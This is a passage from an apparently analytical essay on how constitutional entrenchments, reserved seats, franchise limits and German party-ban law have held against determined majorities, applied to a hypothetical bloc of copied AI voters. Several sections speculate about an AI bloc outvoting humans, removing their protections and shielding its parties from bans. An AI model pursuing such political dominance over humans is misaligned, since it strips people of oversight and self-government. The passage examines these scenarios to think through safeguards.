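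The circumstances were extreme. German troops occupied Paris, the Communist deputies had already lost their seats, and some members who wanted to fight on had sailed for North Africa. War is one of the shocks that Elkins and colleagues associate with the end of constitutions. Yet French voters had elected these deputies in 1936, when left-wing parties won, and few of the deputies had wanted to end the republic a year before they did so. The majority that ended it formed within weeks. If a legislature enfranchised a large number of digital minds on a single day, an equally sudden majority could appear without a war.

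René Cassin, a law professor who had joined the Free French in London, argued that the vote was void because parliament could not give away its power to amend the constitution. In August 1944 de Gaulle's provisional government declared that the Republic had never legally ceased to exist. A new government can therefore use a broken limit as legal grounds for undoing what the majority did, but it must first take power, which in France required Allied armies.

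The two later French constitutions, of 1946 and 1958, repeated the clause, but its authority is still uncertain. The question reopened in 1992, when France had to amend its constitution for the Maastricht Treaty. According to *Eternity Clause* (Witkowski and Serowaniec, 2021), French legal writers came to accept that such a clause would eventually have to yield to a decision by the sovereign people.

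### The Cape franchise, 1910–1956

In the Cape Colony, men of any race could vote if they met a property or income test and could write. The other colonies that formed the Union of South Africa in 1910 restricted the vote almost entirely to white men. As a compromise, section 35 of the South Africa Act preserved the Cape's non-racial franchise. Parliament could remove voters there on grounds of race only if both houses sat together and two thirds of all their members agreed. Section 152 applied the same requirement to any change to section 35 or to section 152 itself, so Parliament could not avoid the requirement by double amendment.

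Black Africans lost this protection in the way the drafters had allowed. J. B. M. Hertzog became prime minister in June 1924 and published bills to remove them from the common roll in 1926. A joint sitting rejected his plan in 1929. In 1934 his party merged with that of his main rival, Jan Smuts, and in April 1936 a joint sitting approved the removal by 169 votes to 11, nearly twelve years after Hertzog took office. The two-thirds rule had forced him to win over his opponents, as supermajority rules are meant to do, but he did not have to persuade the voters he was removing.

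The National Party won the 1948 election with fewer votes than its main opponent, but with a small ally it held 79 of the 153 seats in the lower house. It wanted to remove Coloured voters, the official term for people of mixed descent, many of whom supported the opposition. In 1951 Parliament passed a law removing them, using simple majorities in separate sittings. The government argued that the entrenched procedure had lapsed when Britain gave South Africa full legislative independence in 1931.

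In March 1952 all five judges of the Appellate Division, the highest court, struck the law down. The government responded with a statute that turned Parliament into a "High Court" with power to overrule the judges by simple majority. In November the same five judges struck down that statute too, ruling that the new body was Parliament under another name. The government obeyed both rulings. It won more seats in 1953 but still fell short of a two-thirds majority at joint sittings in 1953 and 1954.

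J. G. Strijdom, who became prime minister at the end of 1954, exploited a gap in the South Africa Act, which protected the two-thirds requirement but allowed an ordinary statute to change the Senate. In 1955 Parliament enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed the method of election, which gave the National Party 77 of them. Parliament also raised the Appellate Division's quorum for constitutional cases to eleven judges, and the government filled the new places. In February 1956 a joint sitting revalidated the 1951 law by 174 votes to 68. The enlarged court upheld the scheme by ten votes to one that November. Oliver Schreiner, the dissenting judge, held that a Senate created to produce a two-thirds vote was not the kind of house the entrenched sections referred to.

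The section lasted seven years and nine months against the National Party. Parliament then moved Coloured voters to a separate roll with four white representatives, and in 1968 it abolished those seats.

Of the four cases described here, South Africa's is the closest to the problem of AI voters, because the majority changed the body whose votes counted towards the threshold. The drafters had entrenched the two-thirds requirement twice over but had not entrenched the composition of the Senate. A two-thirds rule has little value if an ordinary law can decide whose votes make up the total. To protect humans, a rule on amendments therefore needs equally strong rules on citizenship, on copies of AIs and on the composition of both chambers.

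### Portugal, 1976–1989

Portugal's 1976 constitution followed a left-wing military revolution. Article 290 listed fifteen things that no amendment could touch. These included familiar protections, such as the republican form of government, but also parts of a political programme, including collective ownership of the main means of production and land, and democratic planning of the economy. Another article declared the nationalisations that had followed the revolution irreversible.

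Ordinary amendments to Portugal's constitution needed the votes of two thirds of the members of parliament, and five years had to pass between revisions. The first revision, in 1982, left the economic clauses in place. Aníbal Cavaco Silva's centre-right Social Democrats won 148 of the 250 seats in July 1987, nineteen short of two thirds. Portugal had joined the European Communities the year before, and its unamendable economic programme fitted poorly with a common market. In 1988 parliament let the government sell stakes of up to 49 per cent in state companies. That October the Socialists, who had 60 seats, agreed to support a wider revision.

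Portugal's constitutional amendment of July 1989 removed the economic commitments from the unamendable list and replaced them with references to a mixed economy. It also ended the rule that the nationalisations could not be reversed. Jorge Miranda, a leading constitutional scholar, had long argued that parliament could amend the list like any other provision. The Communists objected, but no court stopped the change.

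Portugal's clauses held for just under two years against a government with its own majority. Few people regret their removal, since parties with more than four fifths of the seats had come to see them as an obstacle. The case is still discouraging for a human minority that hopes to entrench an economic guarantee, such as an income above what a digital mind needs, because Article 290 protected a particular distribution of property only until enough voters wanted a different one.

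### Age and holding time

The table gives both measures for each limit. The El Salvador entry is based on the court ruling that let the president stand again, although the constitution's text did not change until 2025.

| Limit | Period in force | Age when it fell | Holding time | How the majority removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity under the Articles of Confederation | 1781–1788 | 7 years | 13 months | New constitution that needed only nine states |
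| French republican form of government | 1884–1940 | 56 years | 24 days | Delegation of power to Pétain |
| Cape franchise, Black African voters | 1910–1936 | 26 years | 11 years 9 months | Two thirds of a joint sitting |
| Cape franchise, Coloured voters | 1910–1956 | 46 years | 7 years 9 months | Enlarged Senate |
| Portuguese economic clauses | 1976–1989 | 13 years | 23 months | Amendment of the clause itself |
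| Salvadoran ban on immediate re-election | 1983–2021 | 38 years | 4 months | Dismissal of the judges |
| Hungarian four-fifths rule | 1995–2010 | 15 years | about 2 months | Repeal by two thirds |

Some of these starting dates are debatable. If the Portuguese count began in January 1980, when a centre-right alliance opposed to the economic clauses first took office, the limits would have held for nine and a half years, though the alliance lost power in 1983. The American majority never took office in the ordinary sense, so its count starts with the convention.

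Seven cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion, but one pattern would hold under most changes to the dates used. Where the majority already had enough votes in the legislature to act alone, as in France, Hungary and El Salvador, the limit fell within four months. Where it lacked the required votes, it took between one and twelve years to find allies or a way around the rule. The limits therefore lasted mostly because majorities were short of votes. The wording of a limit and the number of years it had stood seem to have mattered much less.

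An AI bloc would not be short of votes for long. The National Party began with just under 52 per cent of the lower house and spent nearly eight years trying to get around its missing votes. Under a proportional electoral system, a united bloc that began with the same share and doubled in size every year would have enough voters for two thirds of the seats in about eleven months, without enlarging the Senate. It would then be in the position of Fidesz in 2010, delayed only by the wait for the next election or by whatever the judges could impose.

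### Limits that are still standing

Witkowski and Serowaniec report that 59 of the 193 written constitutions in force contain an eternity clause. The oldest surviving one, in Norway's constitution of 1814, protects the document's "spirit". Looking only at limits that fell can make entrenchment seem weaker than it is, because it leaves out survivors like Norway's. But a limit's survival is little evidence of entrenchment's strength if nobody in power ever wanted to remove it.

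Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law has stood since 1949 but has never been tested by a determined majority. Coalitions of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats held the two-thirds majority needed in the Bundestag in 1966–69, 2005–09 and 2013–17, but none wanted to repeal the clause. The first of these coalitions passed an amendment on secret surveillance that left the clause in place, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it. The clause's 77 years reflect political agreement, so they are weak evidence of whether it would hold without that agreement.

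The US Constitution has guaranteed states equal suffrage in the Senate since 1789. Article V provides that no state may lose its equal vote there without its consent. Many Americans find it unfair that Wyoming has as many senators as California, but no majority in Congress has tried to change this, so the rule appears untested against a determined majority.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal Senate representation for the states came under serious pressure once. When Congress met in December 1865 after the Civil War, its Republican majority refused to seat members from the eleven states that had seceded. In June 1866 the Senate approved the Fourteenth Amendment, which guaranteed citizenship and equal protection to former slaves, by 33 votes to 11. If all 22 absent southern senators had voted against it, the vote would have been tied, far short of the required two thirds. Congress then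 made ratification a condition of return for most of these states, and the last of them did not regain its seats until 1871.

Republicans answered that each house judges the qualifications of its own members and that states in rebellion had forfeited their place. Opponents said that Congress had broken the one promise the Constitution declared unamendable, equal suffrage in the Senate. Whichever side had the better legal argument, a determined majority excluded eleven states for as long as it needed to and restored equal suffrage once the rule no longer got in its way. The cause was good, since the rule, strictly followed, would have given the former slaveholding states a veto over the rights of the people they had enslaved. An entrenched limit protects whoever holds it, which is also a reason for caution about giving one to humans.

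Mexico's ban on presidential re-election, which dates from 1917, survived more narrowly. Elkins presents it as a model of compliance, but Congress relaxed it in the late 1920s so that Álvaro Obregón, a former president, could return after a term out of office. He won the election of July 1928, and an assassin killed him about two weeks later, before he could take office. Mexico restored the full ban in 1933. The ban's present strength owes a good deal to the assassination and to the ruling party's later decision to rotate its leaders.

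### Does entrenchment stop such majorities from forming?

A defender of entrenchment can object that the cases above start too late, because a limit may have most of its effect before any determined majority exists. Politicians do not spend years on a goal they expect to miss, so parties choose other policies, donors fund other campaigns, and removing the limit comes to seem eccentric. This effect does not appear in the record of court rulings and failed votes.

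Two cases provide some direct evidence for this effect. Versteeg and colleagues report that Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he wanted to stay beyond his term but never pursued it because he knew it would not succeed. They reasonably leave him out of their 60 attempts. They do count Zambia's President Frederick Chiluba, as a failed attempt. His supporters had drafted a bill to let him stay, but he withdrew his backing the day before its introduction because he realised that it might fail. The two presidents differ mostly in how far each had gone before he gave up.

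Omitting men like Rawlings can inflate the success rate. Presidents succeeded in 40 of 60 recorded attempts to stay. If another 20 of the 174 who made no attempt had wanted to stay but held back because of the limit, the limits would have failed in 40 of 80 cases. If 60 had held back, the limits would have failed in 40 of 120. Nobody knows the true number, since presidents rarely admit wanting to stay and some who left on time were ready to go.

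Versteeg and colleagues also suggest that term limits might deter better than other rules because anyone can count a president's years in office, so a breach is obvious and gives opponents something to rally around. Governments find it easier to ignore vague provisions. China's authorities restrict speech without amending the constitution's free speech article, but they amended the limit on the president's terms. By the same reasoning, a rule reserving a fixed share of parliamentary seats for humans would probably be easier to defend than a general commitment to human dignity, whose breach lawyers could dispute for years.

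Elkins gives another reason to expect limits to strengthen with time. Citizens have to recognise a violation before they can resist it together, and most people learn about their constitution at school. He and his co-authors have found that constitutions protect certain rights more effectively as they grow older. The French and South African limits were 56 and 46 years old when they fell, so age does not guarantee that a limit will hold, but it may still help on average. Digital minds could know a constitution's text perfectly from the day they were switched on, but they might not be attached to it. In Elkins's account, both knowledge and attachment make citizens willing to oppose a leader who violates the constitution.

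Deterrence also depends on whether a would-be majority expects its chances to improve. Rawlings gave up because he saw no chance of success and had little reason to think that would change. Supporters of a bloc that doubles every year would know that an amendment with no chance at one election may pass at the next. A supermajority rule would then give them a reason to wait and keep making copies. It would discourage only those who doubted that the bloc would keep growing or that its members would keep agreeing.

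Popular resistance stopped most of the failed amendments in the study by Versteeg and colleagues, but it would also change under an AI majority. The movements that succeeded often combined parties, students, trade unions, business interests and clergy, and presidents gave way partly because they could not govern without the work and cooperation of so many people. Humans could still march and strike after losing their majority, but the pressure a strike put on an AI government would depend on how much of the country's work humans still did.

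## What happened when entrenched protections faced a fast-changing electorate?

Groups that feared being outvoted have several times written protections for themselves into law in advance. In Zimbabwe, the protection ended at the time its drafters had agreed it could. In Cyprus, Lebanon and Fiji, the arrangements ended in violence, and only Lebanon's was restored, in revised form. Governments that kept newcomers off the electoral roll mostly got what they wanted, but they often excluded people with a good claim to vote.

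### Zimbabwe's reserved seats

Rhodesia's white government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule and then fought a war against guerrillas to keep power. The Lancaster House conference of 1979 ended the war with a constitution for Zimbabwe. It gave whites 20 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly and a separate electoral roll, which also included Coloured and Asian citizens. Abolishing those seats required a unanimous House for the first seven years and 70 votes after that.

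The 20 seats reserved for whites under the Lancaster House rules did not give them a general veto, because the other 80 members could reach the required 70 votes without them. White members could block only changes to their own seats, for seven years, and to the bill of rights, for ten. A short-lived constitution of early 1979 had reserved 28 seats for whites and required 78 votes to change its protected clauses, so white members could block any such change alone.

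In Zimbabwe's 1985 election, about 34,000 people voted on the white roll and roughly 2.9 million on the common roll. A white-roll vote carried over twenty times the weight of a common-roll vote. The party of Ian Smith, who had led the 1965 rebellion, won 15 of the 20 white seats. "We could never influence government," Smith told the Los Angeles Times (*Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites' Role*), though he thought the seats let whites raise their concerns. According to the same article, the white population fell from more than 200,000 in 1980 to 120,000 in June 1987.

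In August 1987, soon after the seven years ended, the bill abolishing the seats got the 70 votes it needed with the help of four white independents, while Smith's party abstained, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status*. The list of amendments in the *Constitution of Zimbabwe* (1979) shows that it took effect on 21 September, seven years and five months after independence. The other 80 members would fill the vacant seats until the next election, so the ruling party could choose who represented the whites. The newspaper found little reaction among white Zimbabweans and more argument about this interim arrangement than about losing the seats.

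Robert Mugabe's party and its guerrilla ally won 77 of the 80 common-roll seats in Zimbabwe's 1980 election. From their first day in office they disliked the rule that, until April 1990, the bill of rights could be amended only by a unanimous vote. They waited for it to expire, probably because the date was near and the new state needed foreign aid and the white farmers' harvests. An expiry date gives a majority a reason to be patient, but it also lets everyone know when the protection will end. In December 1990 parliament weakened the right to compensation for land, and from 2000 the state seized most of the white-owned farms.

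Zimbabwe's reserved seats also did not go to the minority in most danger. Between 1983 and 1987 the army killed thousands of civilians, most of them Ndebele, in the regions that supported Mugabe's rival Joshua Nkomo. The entrenched bill of rights did not stop the killings.

### Cyprus's unamendable vetoes

The constitution of Cyprus, which took effect on 16 August 1960, was far stricter. Greek Cypriots made up about 77 per cent of the population and Turkish Cypriots 18 per cent. Turkish Cypriots received the vice-presidency, with a veto over foreign affairs, defence and security, and 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives. Laws on taxes, elections and municipalities needed separate majorities among the Greek and the Turkish members, a rule known as a concurrent majority. Forty-eight articles, including these protections, could not be amended. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed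 the settlement by treaty.

Each side soon used its powers against the other. Turkish Cypriot members blocked tax legislation in 1961, partly to press for faster hiring of Turkish Cypriots into the civil service, and the vice-president vetoed a plan for an army of mixed units. The Supreme Constitutional Court had one Greek judge, one Turkish judge and a neutral president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff. In April 1963 it ruled against both communities' leaders in a dispute over separate municipalities. Forsthoff resigned the following month, which left the court unable to sit.

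On 30 November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments that would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities. The Turkish Cypriots rejected them, and fighting broke out three weeks later. Within months about a quarter of Turkish Cypriots had fled their homes and their representatives had left the government. In 1964 Greek Cypriot members passed laws the constitution did not allow, and the reorganised Supreme Court upheld them on the ground of necessity, because the state could not otherwise function.

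The unamendable articles of Cyprus's constitution had held for three years and four months. No majority ever repealed them, and the Republic still treats the constitution as basically in force. The Greek Cypriots governed without the Turkish Cypriots, whose consent it required. The Treaty of Guarantee mattered more in the end, though not as a peaceful safeguard. In 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, Turkey invaded and claimed a right to do so under the treaty. Turkish troops still hold the north of the island.

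The same could happen to a human veto over an AI majority's legislation. If humans used it to block the budget, the majority could argue that the state had to keep functioning, and a court might agree. A narrower veto, covering only the franchise and a few basic rights, would give the majority fewer chances to make that argument.

### Lebanon's missing census

Lebanon protected its Christians by reserving the presidency and a fixed share of parliamentary seats for them. A 1932 census found that Christians were slightly more than half of the population. Under the National Pact of 1943, an unwritten agreement between political leaders, the president was to be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslims, with the Druze counted as Muslims. From 1960, Christians held 54 seats and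 Muslims 45.

No government has held a census since. Everyone suspected by the 1960s that Muslims were the majority, but an official count would have made the ratio very hard to defend. If Muslims were 60 per cent of the population in 1975, a common estimate, Christians had 1.8 times as many seats per head. Because the ratio of seats was fixed, population growth could not change the balance in parliament. Muslim politicians who wanted more seats had to change the ratio, which required the agreement of those who benefited from it.

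Civil war began in Lebanon in April 1975. Its causes included demography, the presence of armed Palestinian groups and the rivalry of neighbouring states. Within a year there was a proposal to give Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament, but the fighting went on for more than a decade. In October 1989 surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, where they accepted equal seats and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. Around 150,000 people are thought to have died in the war.

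The Taif Agreement kept the principle of fixed shares, and the population has continued to change. Christians are now perhaps a third of registered voters but still hold half the seats, about twice as many per voter as Muslims. The new ratio is about as disproportionate as the old one was in 1975.

Lebanon's electoral rules also show that a reserved seat protects a group less when outsiders help choose who holds it. Voters of every religion in a district vote for all its seats, so some Christian members are elected mainly by Muslims. If the same rule applied to seats reserved for humans, an AI majority could choose the human candidates most agreeable to it.

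### Fiji's two coups

Britain brought some 60,000 indentured labourers from India to Fiji between 1879 and 1916, and by the 1940s their descendants outnumbered indigenous Fijians. The independence constitution of 1970 gave each group 22 of the 52 seats in the House of Representatives. The other eight went to voters of European, Chinese and mixed descent, who usually sided with the mainly indigenous Alliance Party. Indigenous Fijians owned most of the land communally, and laws affecting it needed the votes of six of the eight senators nominated by the Great Council of Chiefs. A stricter amendment rule protected these arrangements.

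The Alliance governed until April 1987, when a coalition of the Labour Party and the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party won 28 seats with 47 per cent of the vote. The Alliance won 24 seats with just over 49 per cent. The new prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, was an indigenous Fijian, but only seven of the coalition's 28 members were. On 14 May, about a month after he took office, soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka seized the government in parliament. A second coup in September led to the abrogation of the constitution.

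Nobody had changed the protections for land. The chiefs' senators still had their veto, and the coalition had far too few votes for an amendment. Rabuka's supporters feared what an Indo-Fijian government might do later, and some Alliance politicians had lost their jobs. The overwhelmingly indigenous army made it possible to act on either motive. The new regime's 1990 constitution reserved the office of prime minister and 37 of 70 seats for indigenous Fijians.

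Fiji replaced its constitution with a fairer one in the late 1990s, and in 1999 Mahendra Chaudhry became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister. Gunmen took him hostage in parliament a year later, and his government did not return to power. Tens of thousands of Indo-Fijians had emigrated by then. Their share of the population fell from nearly half in 1986 to under two fifths by 2007, so the coups changed the electorate more than any constitutional clause had.

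In Fiji, the group that the rules protected overthrew the constitution. Humans who still commanded the army and police when an AI bloc first won an election would be in Rabuka's position, and some would surely consider a coup. Protections have to restrain the winners and also reassure the people they protect enough that they accept losing an election.

### Keeping newcomers off the roll

Other majorities left the constitution alone and controlled who could vote. In the 1880s Mormons were perhaps a quarter of the people of Idaho Territory, living mostly in the south-east and voting largely for the Democrats. Their opponents, many of them Republicans, passed a law in 1885 that required voters to take an oath. The statute, as set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. Beason*, disqualified bigamists, polygamists and anyone belonging to an organisation that taught or encouraged polygamy. Most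 Mormons were not polygamists, but their church membership was enough to exclude them.

A court convicted and fined Samuel Davis, a Mormon, after he tried to vote in 1889. He argued that the law he was convicted under violated his religious freedom, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction (Gillman, Graber and Whittington's edition of *Davis v. Beason*). Justice Stephen Field called bigamy and polygamy "crimes by the laws of all civilized and Christian countries" (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Davis v. Beason*). The Court gave little weight to the difference between committing a crime and belonging to a church that approved of it. In *Romer v. Evans* (1996), the Court said that a state could no longer deny people the vote for advocating a practice.

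Some Mormons resigned from the church in 1888 in order to vote, and Idaho legislators responded by backdating the test. *Unconstitutional*, a newspaper item from the 1890s, describes an oath, just struck down by a district judge, that required a voter to swear he had not belonged to such an organisation since 1 January 1888. The church had by then advised its members against new plural marriages, in September 1890, and Idaho soon let Mormons vote again. The exclusion lasted less than a decade and ended largely because Mormons gave up plural marriage. Voters removed the last of the wording from the state constitution only in 1982.

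The case closest in speed to an AI electorate comes from Wasco County, Oregon, where followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, known as Rajneeshees, set up a commune in 1981. From 1982 they outnumbered the residents of the nearby village of Antelope, according to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*. The newcomers seem to have met the residency rules there, while opponents from elsewhere tried to pack the vote, the Oregon Daily Emerald (1983) reported.

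The county was a bigger target. In September 1984 the commune began busing in homeless people from cities across the country, offering free food and lodging. As many as 3,500 may have come, according to The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble*. The commune called this charity, but it also planned to run write-in candidates for the county's governing body and delivered more than 3,000 registration cards to the county clerk. The county had about 12,000 registered voters, according to Offbeat Oregon, so the new arrivals would have made up about a fifth of the enlarged roll. To win, they would have needed low turnout among everyone else. Rajneeshee leaders planned to make other voters sick on election day, and they tested the plan by contaminating salad bars with salmonella. More than 700 people fell ill.

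On 10 October, five weeks after the buses started, the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, announced that she would reject every new voter registration application until the election. State officials had told her that the law allowed this, and each rejection automatically triggered an appeal hearing. Associated Press' *Wasco clerk rejects new voters* (1984) quotes her as saying that she saw organised efforts on both sides to register people fraudulently. A group of outsiders had announced that they would move to the county temporarily to outvote the commune.

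The hearings tested whether applicants intended to stay. In *Wasco voter registration scrutinized*, Berns (1984) reported that Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, planned to hire 50 lawyers to run them. She complained that neither the state's highest court nor the US Supreme Court had said clearly how to establish intent, so her staff made up their own criteria, such as where a person lived and worked and whether they took part in the community. Of the first 174 notices, only 19 went to the commune. At the first hearing, officials accepted 14 of about 200 people. The commune had already stopped bringing in guests, and its one declared candidate withdrew. In the end, 249 of its residents voted, nearly all of them only in their own local contests.

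Oregon later amended its constitution to require voters to register about three weeks before an election. The Bulletin's *Oregon election law’s Rajneeshee hangover* attributes the rule to the affair and suggests that voters reconsider it, though it acknowledges that automatic registration has made the deadline matter less. The rule was aimed at a few thousand people in one county but still applies to everyone in the state.

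Latvia kept a much larger group from voting. Ethnic Latvians fell from about three quarters of the population in 1935 to 52 per cent in 1989, after Soviet annexation, deportations and decades of migration from the rest of the Soviet Union. When Latvia regained independence in 1991, parliament restored citizenship only to people who had held it before the occupation of June 1940 and to their descendants. Roughly 700,000 residents, most of them Russian speakers, became non-citizens without a vote, though they had been free to vote in that year's referendum on independence. From 1995 they could naturalise by passing tests in Latvian and history, and about 150,000 have done so. Fewer than one resident in ten is still a non-citizen, and there has been no serious violence.

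### How the protections ended

| Place | Protection | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 20 of 100 seats for whites | 1980–87 | Lapsed on schedule |
| Cyprus | Vetoes and unamendable articles for Turkish Cypriots | 1960–63 | Broke down in violence |
| Lebanon | Six Christian seats to five Muslim | 1943–89 | Renegotiated after a civil war |
| Fiji | Equal seats, chiefs' veto over land laws | 1970–87 | Broke down in violence |
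| Idaho | Oath that excluded Mormons | 1885–1890s | Kept by limiting who could vote, until the church changed |
| Wasco County | Rejection of new registrations | 1984 | Kept by limiting who could vote, until the commune failed |
| Latvia | Citizenship by pre-war descent | since 1991 | Kept by limiting who could vote, with gradual admission |

The table omits quieter successes such as Åland, an autonomous group of islands in Finland whose Swedish speakers have kept their language and land rights since a League of Nations settlement in 1921. Nobody in Helsinki has strongly wanted to remove those rights, so Åland, like Germany's eternity clause, provides little evidence of how protections hold up against a determined majority.

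Limiting the vote worked in Idaho, Wasco County and Latvia because the people who imposed the limits still controlled the legislature or the registration office, so they didn't have to win a vote against the people they excluded. Humans would lose that advantage once an AI bloc could win elections.

In Cyprus, Lebanon and Fiji, by contrast, both groups were already citizens, and the rules divided power between them. The shares were hard to change peacefully because any change would clearly hurt one group, which could refuse it. Lebanon's arrangement lasted longest, at 46 years, possibly because its terms were vague and nobody counted the population. Cyprus had the strictest rules, and they lasted the shortest time.

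### Whom the rules protected

Several of these protections defended privilege. White Zimbabweans had denied most of the country a meaningful vote for decades and still owned much of the best farmland. Giving them a fifth of the seats was a concession to end a war in which tens of thousands had died, which made it defensible for a few years. Most whites seem to have agreed by 1987 that it had served its purpose. Lebanon's ratio was fair enough in 1943 but became less fair every year, and the state avoided measuring the change by refusing to hold a census.

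The Turkish Cypriots had a better case. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, and the killings and flight of 1963–64 showed that the minority's fears were reasonable. Greek Cypriots could still fairly object that 18 per cent of the population should not be able to stop the collection of taxes. Indigenous Fijians also had something real to protect, and had seen what settlers did to indigenous landowners elsewhere in the Pacific. But the coups were indefensible, because most Indo-Fijians were born in Fiji, their grandparents had come under harsh labour contracts, and indigenous land was already secure.

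Idaho punished people for belonging to a church. Some supporters of the law sincerely objected to what polygamy did to women, but a law aimed at polygamy would have punished only polygamists. Wasco County's officials faced an actual plot and tested residence instead of belief, but their blanket rejection was crude because it also excluded ordinary people who had moved to the county that autumn. Latvia had a strong reason not to let an occupation decide its electorate. That reason was much weaker for denying citizenship to someone born in Riga in 1970 who had never lived anywhere else, and naturalisation should have opened sooner.

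A just cause did not make a group's protections last. The Turkish Cypriots needed protection more than most groups but had it for only three years, while Lebanon's Christians kept a growing advantage for decades. Humans facing an AI majority would resemble both groups, since they would start with nearly all the property and public offices and might also have a great deal to fear.

### Where the parallel fails

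Human populations change slowly. Lebanon had about one Muslim per Christian in 1932 and perhaps one and a half in 1975, a rate at which the ratio doubles about every seventy years. Its politicians had two generations to renegotiate, and they failed. A bloc of digital voters that started equal in number to humans and doubled every year would outnumber them 86 to 1 in about six and a half years. That was roughly the ratio between Zimbabwe's two voter rolls in 1985, and the bloc would reach it before a seven-year guarantee like Zimbabwe's expired.

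Fixed shares would then also become indefensible much faster. If humans held a fifth of the seats, a human vote would count over twenty times as much as a digital one at that point, and over forty times as much a year later. Digital voters with a sense of fairness would object, and human sympathisers might join them, as the four white independents did in Harare.

The protected groups could also leave or call for help. Nearly half of Zimbabwe's whites emigrated within seven years of independence, Indo-Fijians moved to Australia, New Zealand and North America after the coups, and Turkish Cypriots could turn to Turkey, whose army was forty miles away. Humans in one country with an AI majority might still have such options, but they would have very few if most countries enfranchised AI systems at about the same time.

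Human newcomers arrive with their own loyalties, which may be their largest difference from copied digital minds. Bavadra's coalition included both indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians, and Russian speakers in Latvia disagreed about independence. The Rajneeshees learned this within weeks. Their guests had come for a bed and a meal, and many disliked the place. After one angry meeting with the commune's leaders in September 1984, 225 of them went to the nearest bus depot. Some later said that the commune withheld food and bedding from people who refused to register. Someone who copied a digital mind that already supported the cause would not need such pressure.

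## When may a democracy ban a party, and would AI voters' parties meet the test?

Under German and European law, a democracy may ban a party that actively works to destroy democracy and has a real chance of succeeding. A party of AI voters that wanted to end human suffrage would probably meet that test once the bloc was large or growing fast. A party that wanted to spend most of the budget on data centres, or to let digital minds copy themselves without limit, probably would not. A human party that wanted to take the vote away from AI citizens may be the easiest to ban.

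A party ban removes an organisation people could have voted for but leaves their votes in place, unlike the rules that kept newcomers off the roll in Idaho, Wasco County and Latvia. A democracy can therefore use a ban against people who are already citizens, which makes it one of the few defences still available after AI systems get the vote.

### From Loewenstein to the Basic Law

Loewenstein argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights*, two articles in the American Political Science Review in 1937, that fascism was a technique for winning power more than a set of ideas. It appealed to people's emotions and used the freedoms of speech, assembly and the press against the democracies that granted them. He thought reasoned argument would not defeat such a movement, so he wanted democracies to legislate against it. He listed measures that European states had already taken, including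 bans on parties, political uniforms and private militias. He thought democracies could suspend fundamental rights for this purpose, as they did in wartime.

It is uncertain how much Loewenstein influenced the drafters of the Basic Law, who had their own memories of 1933. Carlo Schmid, a leading Social Democrat among them, told the drafting council in 1948 that democrats needed the courage to be intolerant of people who would use democracy to kill it. The resulting provisions were Article 9(2) on associations, Article 18 on individuals and Article 21(2) on parties.

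Under Article 18, a person who abuses freedoms such as speech, assembly or property to fight the "free democratic basic order" forfeits them. Only the Constitutional Court can declare the forfeiture, and the statute on the Court lets the judges take away the person's vote for as long as it lasts. The Court rejected all four applications that federal governments brought between 1952 and 1992. Article 18 would be nearly useless against a bloc of AI copies, because the judges would have to examine what each copy had done, and an owner could make new ones faster than the Court could hear cases.

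In the Federal Returning Officer's English text, Article 21(2) declares parties unconstitutional if they "seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order" or to endanger the state's existence. It would not cover a bloc that voted together without forming a party, but Article 9(2), which prohibits associations directed against the constitutional order, might. The interior minister can ban such associations without going to the Constitutional Court, and the law on associations extends this power to companies with the same aims. A firm that manufactured voters to abolish elections might therefore be easier to ban than the party those voters supported, at least if the firm was in Germany.

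### The German test, step by step

Most of the current test comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), in which the judges refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD).

The Court can ban a party that operates nationwide only if the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government applies, and none of them is obliged to. A bloc of AI voters' parties with more than half of the Bundestag's seats would control that chamber and, by electing the chancellor, the government. Humans could then apply only through the Bundesrat, and only while human parties led enough of the state governments.

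The applicant must also keep the state out of the party's leadership. An earlier attempt to ban the NPD failed in 2003, chiefly because intelligence agencies had informants high up in the party (Theil 2017, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*). The Federal Constitutional Court now requires agencies to drop such informants by the time an application is announced, and it excludes evidence that informants helped to create. An AI party might have an unusually good defence under these rules, because if a state agency had paid for or shaped the training of the AIs that led the party, its lawyers could argue that the state had helped to create the evidence.

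The judges next examine the party's aims. They define the free democratic basic order by three elements, human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, and an attack on any one of them is enough. These elements protect less than the list in Article 79(3). A party may campaign for a monarchy or for abolishing the Länder, though parliament could do neither by amendment. It may also seek to replace parliament with referendums, but not to create a one-party state. The judges look for a party's real aims in its speeches, training materials and newspapers as well as its programme, since parties do not always publish what they intend.

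Aims alone are not enough, because Article 21(2) applies only to a party that "seeks" to achieve them, which means working systematically towards abolishing or undermining the basic order. The party need not break any law. The Court automatically attributes leaders' conduct to the party, but an ordinary member's conduct counts only if the party approved or condoned it. Conduct by supporters outside the party normally counts only if the party influenced or approved of it. This rule is based on the assumption that two people who say the same thing have probably been in contact. Copies of one mind might say the same thing without any contact, so a court would have to decide whether a party is responsible for the conduct of a copy of its chairman.

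There must also be specific and weighty signs that the party's success is at least possible, a test the judges call potentiality. They consider the party's membership and whether it is rising, its money, election results, alliances, seats and methods. Violence, or an atmosphere of fear even in one area, is itself a weighty sign.

Finally, at least six of the eight judges in the senate must vote against the party. In 2003 four of the seven participating judges wanted to continue the case, but the other three were enough to end it. A majority that filled every vacancy in an evenly staggered senate would have three of the eight seats after four and a half years, enough to protect its own party from a ban. It would need another eighteen months to get the four votes required to protect its laws.

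### Why the NPD survived

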